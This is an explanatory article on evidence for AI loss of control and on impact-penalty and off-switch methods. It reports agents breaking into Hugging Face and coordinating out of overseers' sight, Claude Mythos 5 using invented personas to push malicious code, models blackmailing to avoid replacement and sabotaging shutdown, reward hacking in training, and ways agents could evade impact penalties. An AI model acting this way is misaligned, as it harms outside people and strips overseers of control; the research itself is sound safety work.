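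The two accounts differ more in emphasis than in fact. OpenAI also says that beliefs about the grader led many agents to keep attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the right flag. The 60 and 30 percent figures are rough. Wijk and colleagues say the two motives were often hard to tell apart, and they had no time to check the sorting in detail.

Their investigation has other limits. They spent six days at OpenAI and had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model made mistakes, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and had taken part in the attack. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate, six of which closely matched ones METR had already proposed for such cases, but OpenAI set the range of dates. OpenAI could also remove confidential details, although the investigators say it removed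 nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note.

### How training could have led to the attack

OpenAI attributes this behavior to training that had rewarded cheating. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the hidden original, copied it, and received a high reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, but its tools could not set one. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time, and earned its reward. OpenAI also found that agents probed forbidden parts of their environment increasingly often during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

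These rewards were consequentialist in Marklund and colleagues' sense because they didn't depend on how the agent got its result. OpenAI didn't want agents to break into things, but when an unnoticed break-in produced the right result, training made further break-ins more likely.

Training also produced agents that rarely gave up, which developers want because long tasks involve many setbacks. In the ExploitGym test, however, agents were more likely to join the message board when their tasks were harder and when they could spend longer reasoning. OpenAI had not given agents a safe way out of an impossible task, such as a reward for reporting that the task was broken, but it has since begun to train for this.

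Two further habits helped the attack spread. Agents communicated in situations where OpenAI had not allowed it, which OpenAI believes carried over from training its models to work in teams on some tasks. Agents had been leaving one another notes during training since May. They also adopted one another's goals too readily. One agent paused because it thought an action on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, but it went ahead when another agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

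The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from OpenAI's later search for behaviours it already had in mind. The search showed that these behaviours became more common during training, but not that they were necessary for the attack. Wijk and colleagues had no remit to study training, so nobody outside the company has checked the explanation.

In a later experiment, OpenAI gave models the same kind of hacking task with the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in ChatGPT. The models' tendency to break into other systems could fall by a factor of more than 100. An agent with a fixed goal of passing at any cost should not change so much because of a few paragraphs of instructions. The behaviour looks more like a set of habits that depend on the situation, which would make it easier to prevent in familiar settings but harder to predict in new ones.

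### How people missed the warnings

The fourth step of the argument is that people cannot correct the agent in time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents in an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop it. A week later, the agents' activity brought down the service they were using to communicate. OpenAI repaired it, wiped the messages without realising what they meant, and restarted the tests.

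The agents didn't defeat a determined effort to stop them. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses, in which one AI model reads another's reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This supports critics who expect people to learn from failures and correct them. But the incident also shows how one team at a company can have the right information while another restarts the system. The attack faded partly by luck, because many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why.

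### The AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5

Later that month, a similar, smaller incident occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its researchers tested seven models on a hacking challenge in a simulated network, in 122 runs altogether. They deliberately left the internet connected and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations.

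Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that they occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run out of 35.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being told to.

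The goal was again to complete a hacking task, with getting help from other agents as one of the subgoals. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left. Impossible tasks were again part of the cause. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed. But the mistake can't be the whole explanation, because in other runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly and still went beyond it.

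AISI (2026) tested whether the model attacked because it thought everything was part of the simulation. They replayed the scenario in simulation and changed what the model knew. Telling it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid justifications. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers.

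The replays suggest that the model adopted its mistaken belief because it was convenient. If the belief had caused the attacks, correcting it should have prevented many of them. This is a serious problem for monitoring, because an overseer who reads that an agent believes it is in a simulation may take that as an innocent explanation.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they more often said they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the drop in attacks. Carlsmith had warned of this ambiguity.

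Anthropic had already found four incidents of its own. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an outside partner had built hacking tests and told Claude in the instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access. A configuration mistake had left it connected, and it got into the systems of real organisations. The two recurring faults Anthropic identified were biased reasoning, in which Claude ignored or misread signs that it was on the real internet, and a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

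The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, so such behaviour is rare across everything the models did. But in most of those transcripts the model probably had neither a hacking task nor access to outside systems, so the search is weak evidence of how often an agent with both would misuse those systems. The nine runs out of 43 in AISI's test are better evidence, though only for one model in one unusual set-up.

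### Earlier experiments on replacement and shutdown

Before these incidents, the best-known evidence came from staged experiments in 2025. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave each of 16 models control of a fictional company's email account. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the plan. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 percent of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80 percent.

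Palisade Research, a nonprofit, asked models to solve maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the program in 7 of 100.

Many researchers objected that these situations were contrived. The emails in Anthropic's experiment contained little besides the threat and the means of blackmail, and the designers had closed off most other ways for the model to reach its goal. A model could reasonably treat this as a story in which blackmail was the obvious next step. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs in which it wrote that it thought the situation was real, compared with 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. This is some evidence that it was not just acting out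 a story, although a model's stated beliefs may not be what drives its behaviour.

Critics objected that the instructions in Palisade's experiment conflicted. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the experiment but stated clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, and the models they tested stopped resisting. This suggests that o3 resisted shutdown to finish its work rather than to stay on for its own sake. That makes little difference to Russell's argument, since his coffee-fetching robot also resists shutdown to finish its task. But the result shows that better instructions can remove some of the resistance.

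Newer, more capable models behave better in some of these tests and worse in others. Anthropic says that its models since Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, have not blackmailed anyone in its experiment. However, a developer can train against a famous test, and a model may recognise it. In AISI's staged tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research, Claude Mythos Preview carried on with sabotage about twice as often as the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, while Claude Opus 4.7 did not show the same problem. AISI warned that it could not rule out that models were behaving differently because they knew they were in a test. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked outside software projects without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had in simulations.

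### Steady pursuit of a wrong goal, or incoherence

All these cases could give the impression that AI systems fail by pursuing the wrong goal consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) found something different in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They gave models the same task many times and split the errors into two parts. Bias is the part that stays the same from one attempt to the next, as it would if the model were steadily aiming at the wrong thing. Variance is the part that changes. Their measure of incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

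incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose the right answer to a problem is 10. One model answers 14 every time, so its bias is 4, its variance is 0 and its incoherence is 0. Another answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half. Its average answer is correct, so its bias is 0, but its variance is 16 and its incoherence is 1. Both models have an average squared error of 16, but only the first fails in a way that looks like a wrong goal.

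Hägele and colleagues found that, across the tasks and models they tested, failures became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning or acting. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but on hard tasks they were often equally or less coherent. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that pursues a goal step by step. As the networks grew, they learned the right goal faster than they learned to pursue it reliably. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of an unintended goal.

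This is evidence against treating present-day models as the ideal planners of the theorems. An agent that loses track of what it is doing after a few hours can't carry out a plan that takes months. But the measure has weaknesses as a guide to catastrophe. It is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise because bias has fallen, even if behaviour is no more erratic. It is also based on results, and an agent that pursues the same wrong goal every time may get different results depending on which openings it finds. Mythos 5 was trying to complete the challenge in all 43 runs but attacked outsiders in only nine, which would count as high variance.

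The Hugging Face incident supports both sides. Many agents had no clear idea of how the attack would help them, and OpenAI quotes one that noticed it had drifted from its original task. Agents also got in one another's way and ignored requests to stop. Yet the group kept up a difficult attack for days. When one agent stopped or lost track of its task, others could take over from its notes. Hägele and colleagues measured models working alone, so their results don't show how far a large group can make up for its members' incoherence.

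### How strong the evidence is

In October 2026, Uuk and colleagues published a systematic review of the experiments, covering 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. They looked for eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control and concluded overall that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible".

That judgment describes the quality and direction of the evidence, and it doesn't mean that loss of control is unlikely. Three of the researchers separately rated each study on whether it measured the intended property, whether it covered all of that property, and whether the results would carry over to real use. A study that clearly failed any of these criteria counted as speculative. If most of the ratings were cautionary, the finding counted as weakly plausible, or as weakly implausible if it was evidence against the property. Only a study with mostly sound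 ratings could make a property count as highly plausible or implausible.

| Property | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Weakly plausible |
| Agency | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralization | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Weakly implausible |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative |

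Deception had the most evidence, with seven assessments, but much of it came from artificial set-ups in which a model might have been following a familiar pattern. The two studies of autonomous replication provided opposing evidence. Overall, the studies were weakest on whether their results would carry over to real use, and none rated highly on this. The researchers also acknowledge that they chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results, yet the evidence still reached only the weaker grade.

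The incidents in the summer of 2026 had much of the realism that those experiments lacked. Hugging Face's servers and the software maintainer were real, and nobody had designed the situations to tempt an agent into attacking them. This greatly strengthens the evidence for reward hacking, and the people Mythos 5 invented do the same for deception. The verdict on situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and what is happening to it, now looks out of date. The ExploitGym agents knew which test they were taking, looked up the paper about it and planned around the grader. But they were wrong about how the grader worked, and Mythos 5 reasoned that real people were simulated, so the models' knowledge was extensive but unreliable.

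There was little evidence that the agents tried to preserve themselves, since some gave up their own runs when others asked them to. Both incidents also took place in hacking tests without the usual safeguards, where the task was to break into something. An agent that handles invoices would have to depart much further from its instructions to do the same. The agents were trying to pass a test that would end within days, so they had no reason to seek power that would last longer.

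## Impact measures: penalising large changes to the world

OpenAI could have forbidden its agents to attack Hugging Face, but only if someone had thought of it beforehand. Since designers can't list everything an agent should leave alone, some researchers have tried to discourage large changes in general by subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward:

total reward = task reward − λ × deviation from a comparison state

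Researchers call a penalty for changing the world an impact measure. It is meant to discourage side effects, which are changes that the goal neither asks for nor forbids. Designers measure change from a state of the world called the comparison state, and the number λ sets how much the penalty matters.

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) proposed an impact penalty for AI systems powerful enough to be dangerous. Ideally, an AI told to make paperclips would make a few more of them and otherwise leave the world as it was. The paper capped the task reward so that no number of paperclips could outweigh a large penalty. It measured impact by comparison with a world in which the AI had never been switched on. The AI would estimate billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange, for both worlds.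 The penalty is the largest value of |P(v | on) − P(v | off)|, where v is one possible set of values for all these quantities. No single quantity matters much, but an AI could hardly take over the world without disturbing some of them.

Impact measures are attractive because impact may be easier to specify than human values. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, point out that people who disagree about whether an invasion is good can still agree that it is a large change. Errors in the measure can also be fairly harmless, because overrating some changes makes the agent less useful but not more dangerous. If the task reward is wrong but the agent has changed little in the world, its designers can correct the reward and try again.

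### Choosing the comparison state

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three choices, partly with an example of a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase will fall off the end and break unless the agent takes it off the belt, and the agent earns a reward for doing so. The designers want the agent to take the vase off and then stop.

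The simplest comparison is with the world when the agent started. This works for the vase, which was whole at the start, but it penalises every change, including those other people make. If the belt is carrying sushi to a hungry customer, the agent has a reason to take the dish away before the customer can eat it, which researchers call interference.

Comparing with the world in which the agent never acted solves that problem, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But the vase breaks in that world, so once the agent has rescued it, the intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. Suppose the rescue gives a reward of 50 and the deviation is penalised 2 per step for the remaining 20 steps. An agent that leaves the vase safe ends up with 10, while one that offsets the rescue, as this is called, by putting the vase straight back on the belt keeps nearly all of the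 50.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) instead compares each action with doing nothing at that step. The agent is then penalised for the rescue only once, when it earns the reward. Afterwards, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back on the belt. However, this comparison can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole a moment later, and by the time it falls, it would have fallen even if the agent had done nothing at that step. The paper therefore uses a model of the environment to simulate what would follow each option if the agent did nothing further, and compares the two simulated futures.

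This still misses some harm. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens a door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. The agent is penalised for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it later closes the door, so it has no reason to close it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore go back to comparing with the world in which the agent never acted.

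Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain why neither comparison is satisfactory. The agent should undo an action that was only a means, like opening the door, but not one whose result was the purpose of the task, like saving the vase. The first comparison allows both kinds of undoing, and the second discourages both. One possible fix is to keep rewarding the agent for as long as the vase is safe, but Lindner and colleagues object that this reward might be large enough to justify other damage, that many tasks have no clear finished state, and that the agent would gain a reason to avoid being switched off.

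Both comparisons also assume that doing nothing is harmless. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) note in *SafeLife 1.0* that an agent driving a car might conclude that letting go of the wheel is the least disruptive action. Designers could choose a safer default, such as following the road, but they would need a suitable default for every task.

### Measuring the deviation

One way to measure deviation is by how hard it would be to return to the comparison state. Let R(x → y) be γ^N, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from state x to state y and γ is a discount rate of at most 1. If the agent can't reach y, R is 0. (In a world with chance events, R is the average of γ^N under the best plan.) The simplest measure is 1 − R(current → comparison). It reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible change, so an agent that has to break one vase gets no extra penalty for breaking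 a hundred.

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, looks at every state the world could be in:

deviation = average over all states s of max(0, R(comparison → s) − R(current → s))

Suppose there are three vases, which the agent can break but not mend, and γ is 1. The world has eight possible states, and the agent can reach all of them while the vases are whole. After it breaks one vase, it can reach only four, so the deviation is 4/8, or 0.5. After it breaks all three, it can reach only one, and the deviation is 7/8, or 0.875. Each broken vase adds less to the penalty than the one before. The first adds 0.5 and the third only 0.125, so an agent that has already done great damage incurs little further penalty for doing more. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others, guided by people's feedback. That would help, but it brings back part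 of the work of specifying what people value.

Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. The designers give the agent some auxiliary goals, which can be random and have nothing to do with its task. For each auxiliary goal i, Q_i(a) is the highest total reward the agent could expect if it took action a now and then pursued that goal perfectly. The penalty is the total change in these values compared with doing nothing, divided by their total when doing nothing:

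total reward = task reward − λ × Σ |Q_i(a) − Q_i(nothing)| / Σ Q_i(nothing)

Suppose an agent has to carry a box past the conveyor belt. Taking the direct route earns a reward of 1 but knocks the vase off the belt. The detour earns 0.8 because it is slower. The two auxiliary goals are to put flowers in the vase and to polish the floor.

| Action | Task reward | Q for flowers | Q for floor | Penalty before λ |
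|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Direct route | 1 | 0 | 8 | (10 + 2)/20 = 0.6 |
| Detour | 0.8 | 9 | 9 | (1 + 1)/20 = 0.1 |

The agent's choice then depends on λ:

| λ | Direct route | Detour | Do nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0 | Direct route |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0 | Detour |
| 10 | −5.00 | −0.20 | 0 | Do nothing |

The agent takes the detour for any λ between 0.4 and 8. Designers could start with a very high λ and lower it until the agent did something useful. But Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the safe range may be tiny or nonexistent. If the detour's penalty were 0.5 instead of 0.1, the agent would never choose it. As λ fell, the agent would do nothing until λ reached about 1.67, and then it would take the route that breaks the vase.

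### Why the penalty covers gaining power

The formula counts gains as well as losses. Suppose the agent could also take the master key to the factory, which would raise both Q values from 10 to 20. The penalty would be 20/20, or 1, so at λ = 1 it would cancel the whole reward for carrying the box. A penalty for losses alone would be zero. The power-seeking theorems define power roughly as an agent's average ability to achieve many goals, so random auxiliary goals give a rough estimate of how much power an action brings. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) presents the method in these terms.

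Turner and colleagues wanted their agent to remain open to correction. If the agent would be switched off when it does nothing, disabling the off-switch greatly increases what it can achieve, so the penalty is large. Comparing this action with doing nothing for a single step understates the increase, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. Suppose there is one auxiliary goal, which gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on, and the discount rate is 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 250, and disabling it one step later is worth 249. The unscaled penalty is therefore 1 when it should be 250. Simulating further steps in which the agent does nothing corrects this.

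The drawback is that the penalty also applies to improvements that people would welcome. For example, a robot that repaired a broken machine would be penalised because the repair would make many goals easier to achieve.

### Rewarding the agent for future tasks

The future-tasks method starts from the idea that side effects matter because people may want something else done afterwards in the same place. A broken vase rules out every later task that needs it. Krakovna and colleagues give the agent a bonus for keeping such tasks possible. In a world without chance events, the bonus is

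β × D × average over future tasks i of γ^max(N_i, N′_i)

with the following meanings:

- β is the importance of future tasks compared with the present one.
- D is 1 when the present task ends and 1 − γ before that.
- N_i is the number of steps the agent would need to complete task i from the current state.
- N′_i is the number it would need from the comparison state, in which it has done nothing since the start.

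If γ is 0.9, and putting flowers in the vase would take 3 steps from the current state and 5 from the comparison state, that task contributes 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If the agent breaks the vase, the task contributes 0 because it is no longer possible. The task also contributes 0 if the vase would have broken anyway, whatever the agent does, which removes the reason to take the customer's sushi. But in a world without chance, the method gives the same incentives as relative reachability with the same comparison state, so offsetting remains a problem.

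### Results in gridworlds and SafeLife

Researchers first tested these methods in gridworlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves between squares. Turner and colleagues used five, in which the agent could go wrong by pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to someone.

| Penalty | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
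|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, compared with the start | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Attainable utility, compared with never acting | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |

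The table doesn't show that goals are a better basis than states, because the version of relative reachability in this test counted only losses and compared the world with one in which the agent never acted. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests with their choices on both points. It is more surprising that random auxiliary goals worked at all, and that five were enough in the crate test. According to the researchers, damage such as a stuck crate makes many different goals harder to achieve, so even a random goal is likely to be affected.

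In the future-tasks experiments, an agent with no bonus caused 2 side effects per episode in a puzzle with two boxes and two coins, while an agent with an exactly calculated bonus caused none. With three boxes and three coins, the exact method ran out of memory. Approximating the bonus with a small neural network reduced side effects from 3 to 1.04 in the larger puzzle and from 2 to 0.53 in the smaller one.

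Wainwright and Eckersley's SafeLife is a harder test. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for building some patterns or removing others. It earns nothing for preserving the fragile green patterns nearby, and a careless move can make them collapse. The side-effect score, which the agent never sees, measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent.

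In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained agents on four SafeLife tasks with a single auxiliary goal. They created this goal by recording 100,000 steps of random play and training a program to compress each view of the grid into one number, which became the auxiliary reward.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | Task reward |
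|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, fewer green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while other cells grow at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |

A cruder penalty, which counted the cells that differed from the start, led to fewer side effects than the attainable-utility penalty in two of the tasks. But the agent with this cruder penalty also earned less, and with random growth it usually earned nothing. Raising λ to 0.5 made the attainable-utility agent more cautious, and raising it further stopped it from moving.

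These results are encouraging, since SafeLife has billions of possible states and the gridworlds had only dozens. But using four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than using one, which is hard to explain because more goals had helped in the gridworlds. The SafeLife agents also had no way to gain much power, so the experiments tested the method against careless damage, not against an agent trying to take control.

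### How a capable agent could get round the penalty

An agent can reduce its total penalty by spreading a change over many small steps. The attainable-utility formula divides the penalty by what the agent could already achieve, which grows as the agent gains power. An agent that makes itself ten times as able in one step incurs a penalty of 9λ. If it gains 1 percent at a time, it needs about 230 steps, and its total penalty is only about 2.3λ. Comparing with the world in which the agent never acted would catch the accumulated change but would bring back offsetting. Many agents could also have a large combined impact even if each had a small one. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to what the others do, but they call this a patch and want a proof that no further problems exist.

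An agent could also avoid some impact penalties by building a helper. Relative reachability and attainable utility measure only what the agent itself can do. Naiff and Goel report Stuart Armstrong's argument that an agent could therefore create a second agent, give up control of it, and let it gain power that the first would have been penalised for gaining. The first agent could also persuade a person to do the work. A penalty for losing abilities is harder to evade in this way, but a very powerful agent could do great harm and still keep its own options open. A measure of changes to the world, such as Armstrong and Levinstein's, which tracks billions of quantities, doesn't have this loophole because it counts changes no matter who causes them. AI agents can already hand work to one another, as they did in the Hugging Face incident.

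Some tasks require a large effect. An AI with a strong impact penalty would not deflect an asteroid heading for Earth, because saving everyone changes the world enormously. Armstrong and Levinstein propose using two AIs to aim a laser at the asteroid. Each works out one coordinate, and its goal covers only the case in which the other is switched off. The laser would miss in that case, so giving the correct coordinate counts as low impact. This fails if either AI can detect that the other is running and act on it.

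The same difficulty is harder to avoid in Russell's cancer example. A cure would change billions of lives, so a penalty strong enough to prevent the tumours might also prevent the cure. In a smaller example from Lindner and colleagues, a chemical plant's AI is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. The AI may choose a process that makes a little poison over one that makes a lot of harmless oxygen. No value of λ fixes this, because the measure doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

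### Calculating the penalty in the real world

Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states. A world with a million states has a trillion pairs, and any real environment has far more states. Attainable utility needs only one learned value function for each auxiliary goal, but it still requires an estimate of what would happen if the agent did nothing.

That estimate is hard to make because small causes can have large effects. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that serves a voter apricots instead of biscuits on election day and so changes the result of a very close election. They think this shouldn't count as high impact, since many trivial events could have done the same. They propose comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of individual histories. Lindner and colleagues add that better prediction can make the problem worse. An agent that could foresee all the distant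 consequences of moving would incur a large penalty for every movement, and if λ were low enough to let it act, the penalty might no longer prevent real harm.

The agent also calculates the penalty using its own beliefs about the world. Naiff and Goel warn that this gives it an incentive to adopt beliefs that make its plans seem to change very little. Claude Mythos 5, for example, reasoned that the real people it was targeting were simulated, and an impact penalty based on that belief would have been close to zero.

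### Calibrating the penalty with overseers

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility to language-model agents. They replace the Q values with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller language models that rate a proposed action from 1 to 10. The agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

U(a) − λ × Σ |q_i(a) − q_i(default)|

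where U(a) is the agent's own score for the action, q_i(a) is the score from overseer i, and the default is a cautious action that the designers have chosen. Nobody has to calculate what the agent could achieve under other goals.

The designers also have a program adjust λ as the agent works. After each action, they record a loss between 0 and 1 for how badly it turned out, and the program changes λ by η × (loss − α), where α is the average loss they will accept and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a harmful action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.285, and a harmless one with a loss of 0 lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 harmless actions to cancel the increase from one harmful action, which keeps harmful actions at about one in twenty.

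Overman and Bayati prove that after n actions the average loss is at most

α + ((λ_max − λ_start)/η + 1)/n

where λ_max is a level at which the agent always takes the default. If λ starts at 0 and λ_max is 3, the second term is 0.11 after 100 actions and 0.011 after 1,000. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces. It does assume that the default never causes a loss, that the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from the default, and that the designers learn how each action turned out. Noisy or delayed information weakens the bound somewhat.

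The guarantee limits how often harm occurs but not how severe it is. A loss can't exceed 1, so a catastrophe would count as a single mistake, and the program would raise λ only after the catastrophe had happened. Overman and Bayati accept that their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend monitoring for those separately.

In the main experiment, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each of 300 real software problems, each with a different amount of effort. About half the time, the researchers secretly told it to put a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 rated each patch after seeing it alongside four randomly chosen files. The default was the patch written with the least effort.

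| Rule for choosing a patch | Flawed patches chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method came close to its targets, but the overseers contributed little. A rule that ignored them and picked the thorough patch at random one time in eleven, and the default otherwise, would also choose flawed patches 5 percent of the time, and would solve about 13.5 percent of the problems, only 0.8 percentage points fewer than the method. The method came close mostly because adjusting λ made the agent fall back on the default often enough. But adjusting λ has an advantage over a fixed random rule, because it kept the rate of flawed choices within about 2 points of the target when the researchers raised the share of sabotaged patches from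 20 to 80 percent partway through.

The overseers seem to have been more useful in MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that labels unethical choices. In one game, an agent without a penalty had a violation rate of 21.5 percent and scored 54.0. With a target of 15 percent, the violation rate fell to 12.7 percent and the score was 55.5. The strictest target, 5 percent, lowered the violation rate to 6.2 percent but also reduced the score to 39.5.

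### Use in current AI systems

It is unclear whether any frontier laboratory uses an impact penalty in the models it releases. DeepMind researchers developed relative reachability and the future-tasks method, but their published experiments were in gridworlds. The monitoring and training changes that OpenAI described after the Hugging Face incident are not impact penalties.

Researchers measure side effects when they test language-model agents. According to *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026), recent tests concentrate on actions that change something and treat reading information as at worst a waste of effort. The paper studies cases in which reading has a side effect, because it can't be undone and rules out a change the agent needs to make.

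Ordinary training may already limit a model's impact to some extent. Naiff and Goel compare ChatGPT's refusals to an agent choosing to do nothing when an action could have a large impact. They suggest training models on people's ratings of how much impact an action has, which would remove the need to define impact with a formula. They warn that a model might learn to exploit errors in the ratings, as with other learned rewards.

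## Other ways to give an agent its goal

An impact measure such as attainable utility preservation leaves the flawed goal in place and penalises some of the actions the agent takes to achieve it. Developers can also change how the agent gets or pursues its goal. They can leave the agent uncertain about what people want, limit how hard it optimises, or reward its actions instead of their results.

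### Leaving the agent uncertain about the goal

In an assistance game, a person and an agent both score points for how well things go for the person, but the agent doesn't know exactly what the person wants. It starts with a probability for each thing the person might want and treats the person's behaviour as evidence. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies shutdown with a very small game of this kind. The agent has an action in mind and can do it at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the agent off.

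Suppose the electricity company's agent has prepared an update worth +10 to the company with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Switching off is worth 0, and the engineer on duty knows whether the update is good.

- Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.
- Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the engineer stops the bad update.

The agent does better by leaving its off-switch alone, because it treats shutdown as evidence that the update was bad. An agent with a fixed goal would treat shutdown as an obstacle. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person decides rationally, waiting for their decision is never worse, and is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could turn out well or badly.

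People make mistakes, however. If the engineer makes the wrong decision a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 8 − 12e:

| Engineer's error rate | Value of waiting | Value of acting at once | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 4 | Wait |
| 10% | 6.8 | 4 | Wait |
| 33% | 4 | 4 | Equal |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | Act at once |

Sometimes the agent is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off-switch. But an agent that underestimates people's judgment would use the same reasoning to ignore a competent engineer.

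Errors in the agent's prior, the probabilities it starts with, cause a similar problem. Suppose the agent puts the chance that the update is good at 0.99, when it is really 0.8. It calculates that acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, where e is the engineer's error rate, so it waits only if it expects e to be below about 2 percent. If e is 10 percent, the agent acts at once, and the company gets an average of 4 instead of 6.8. An agent that was certain the update was good would defer only to an engineer who never made mistakes.

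If the agent's beliefs about the value of the action follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

σ² × s − |μ| × c

where s is how sharply the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and c is the chance that the person overrules the agent's best guess. The first term grows with the agent's uncertainty and with the person's judgment. The second is what the agent would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random.

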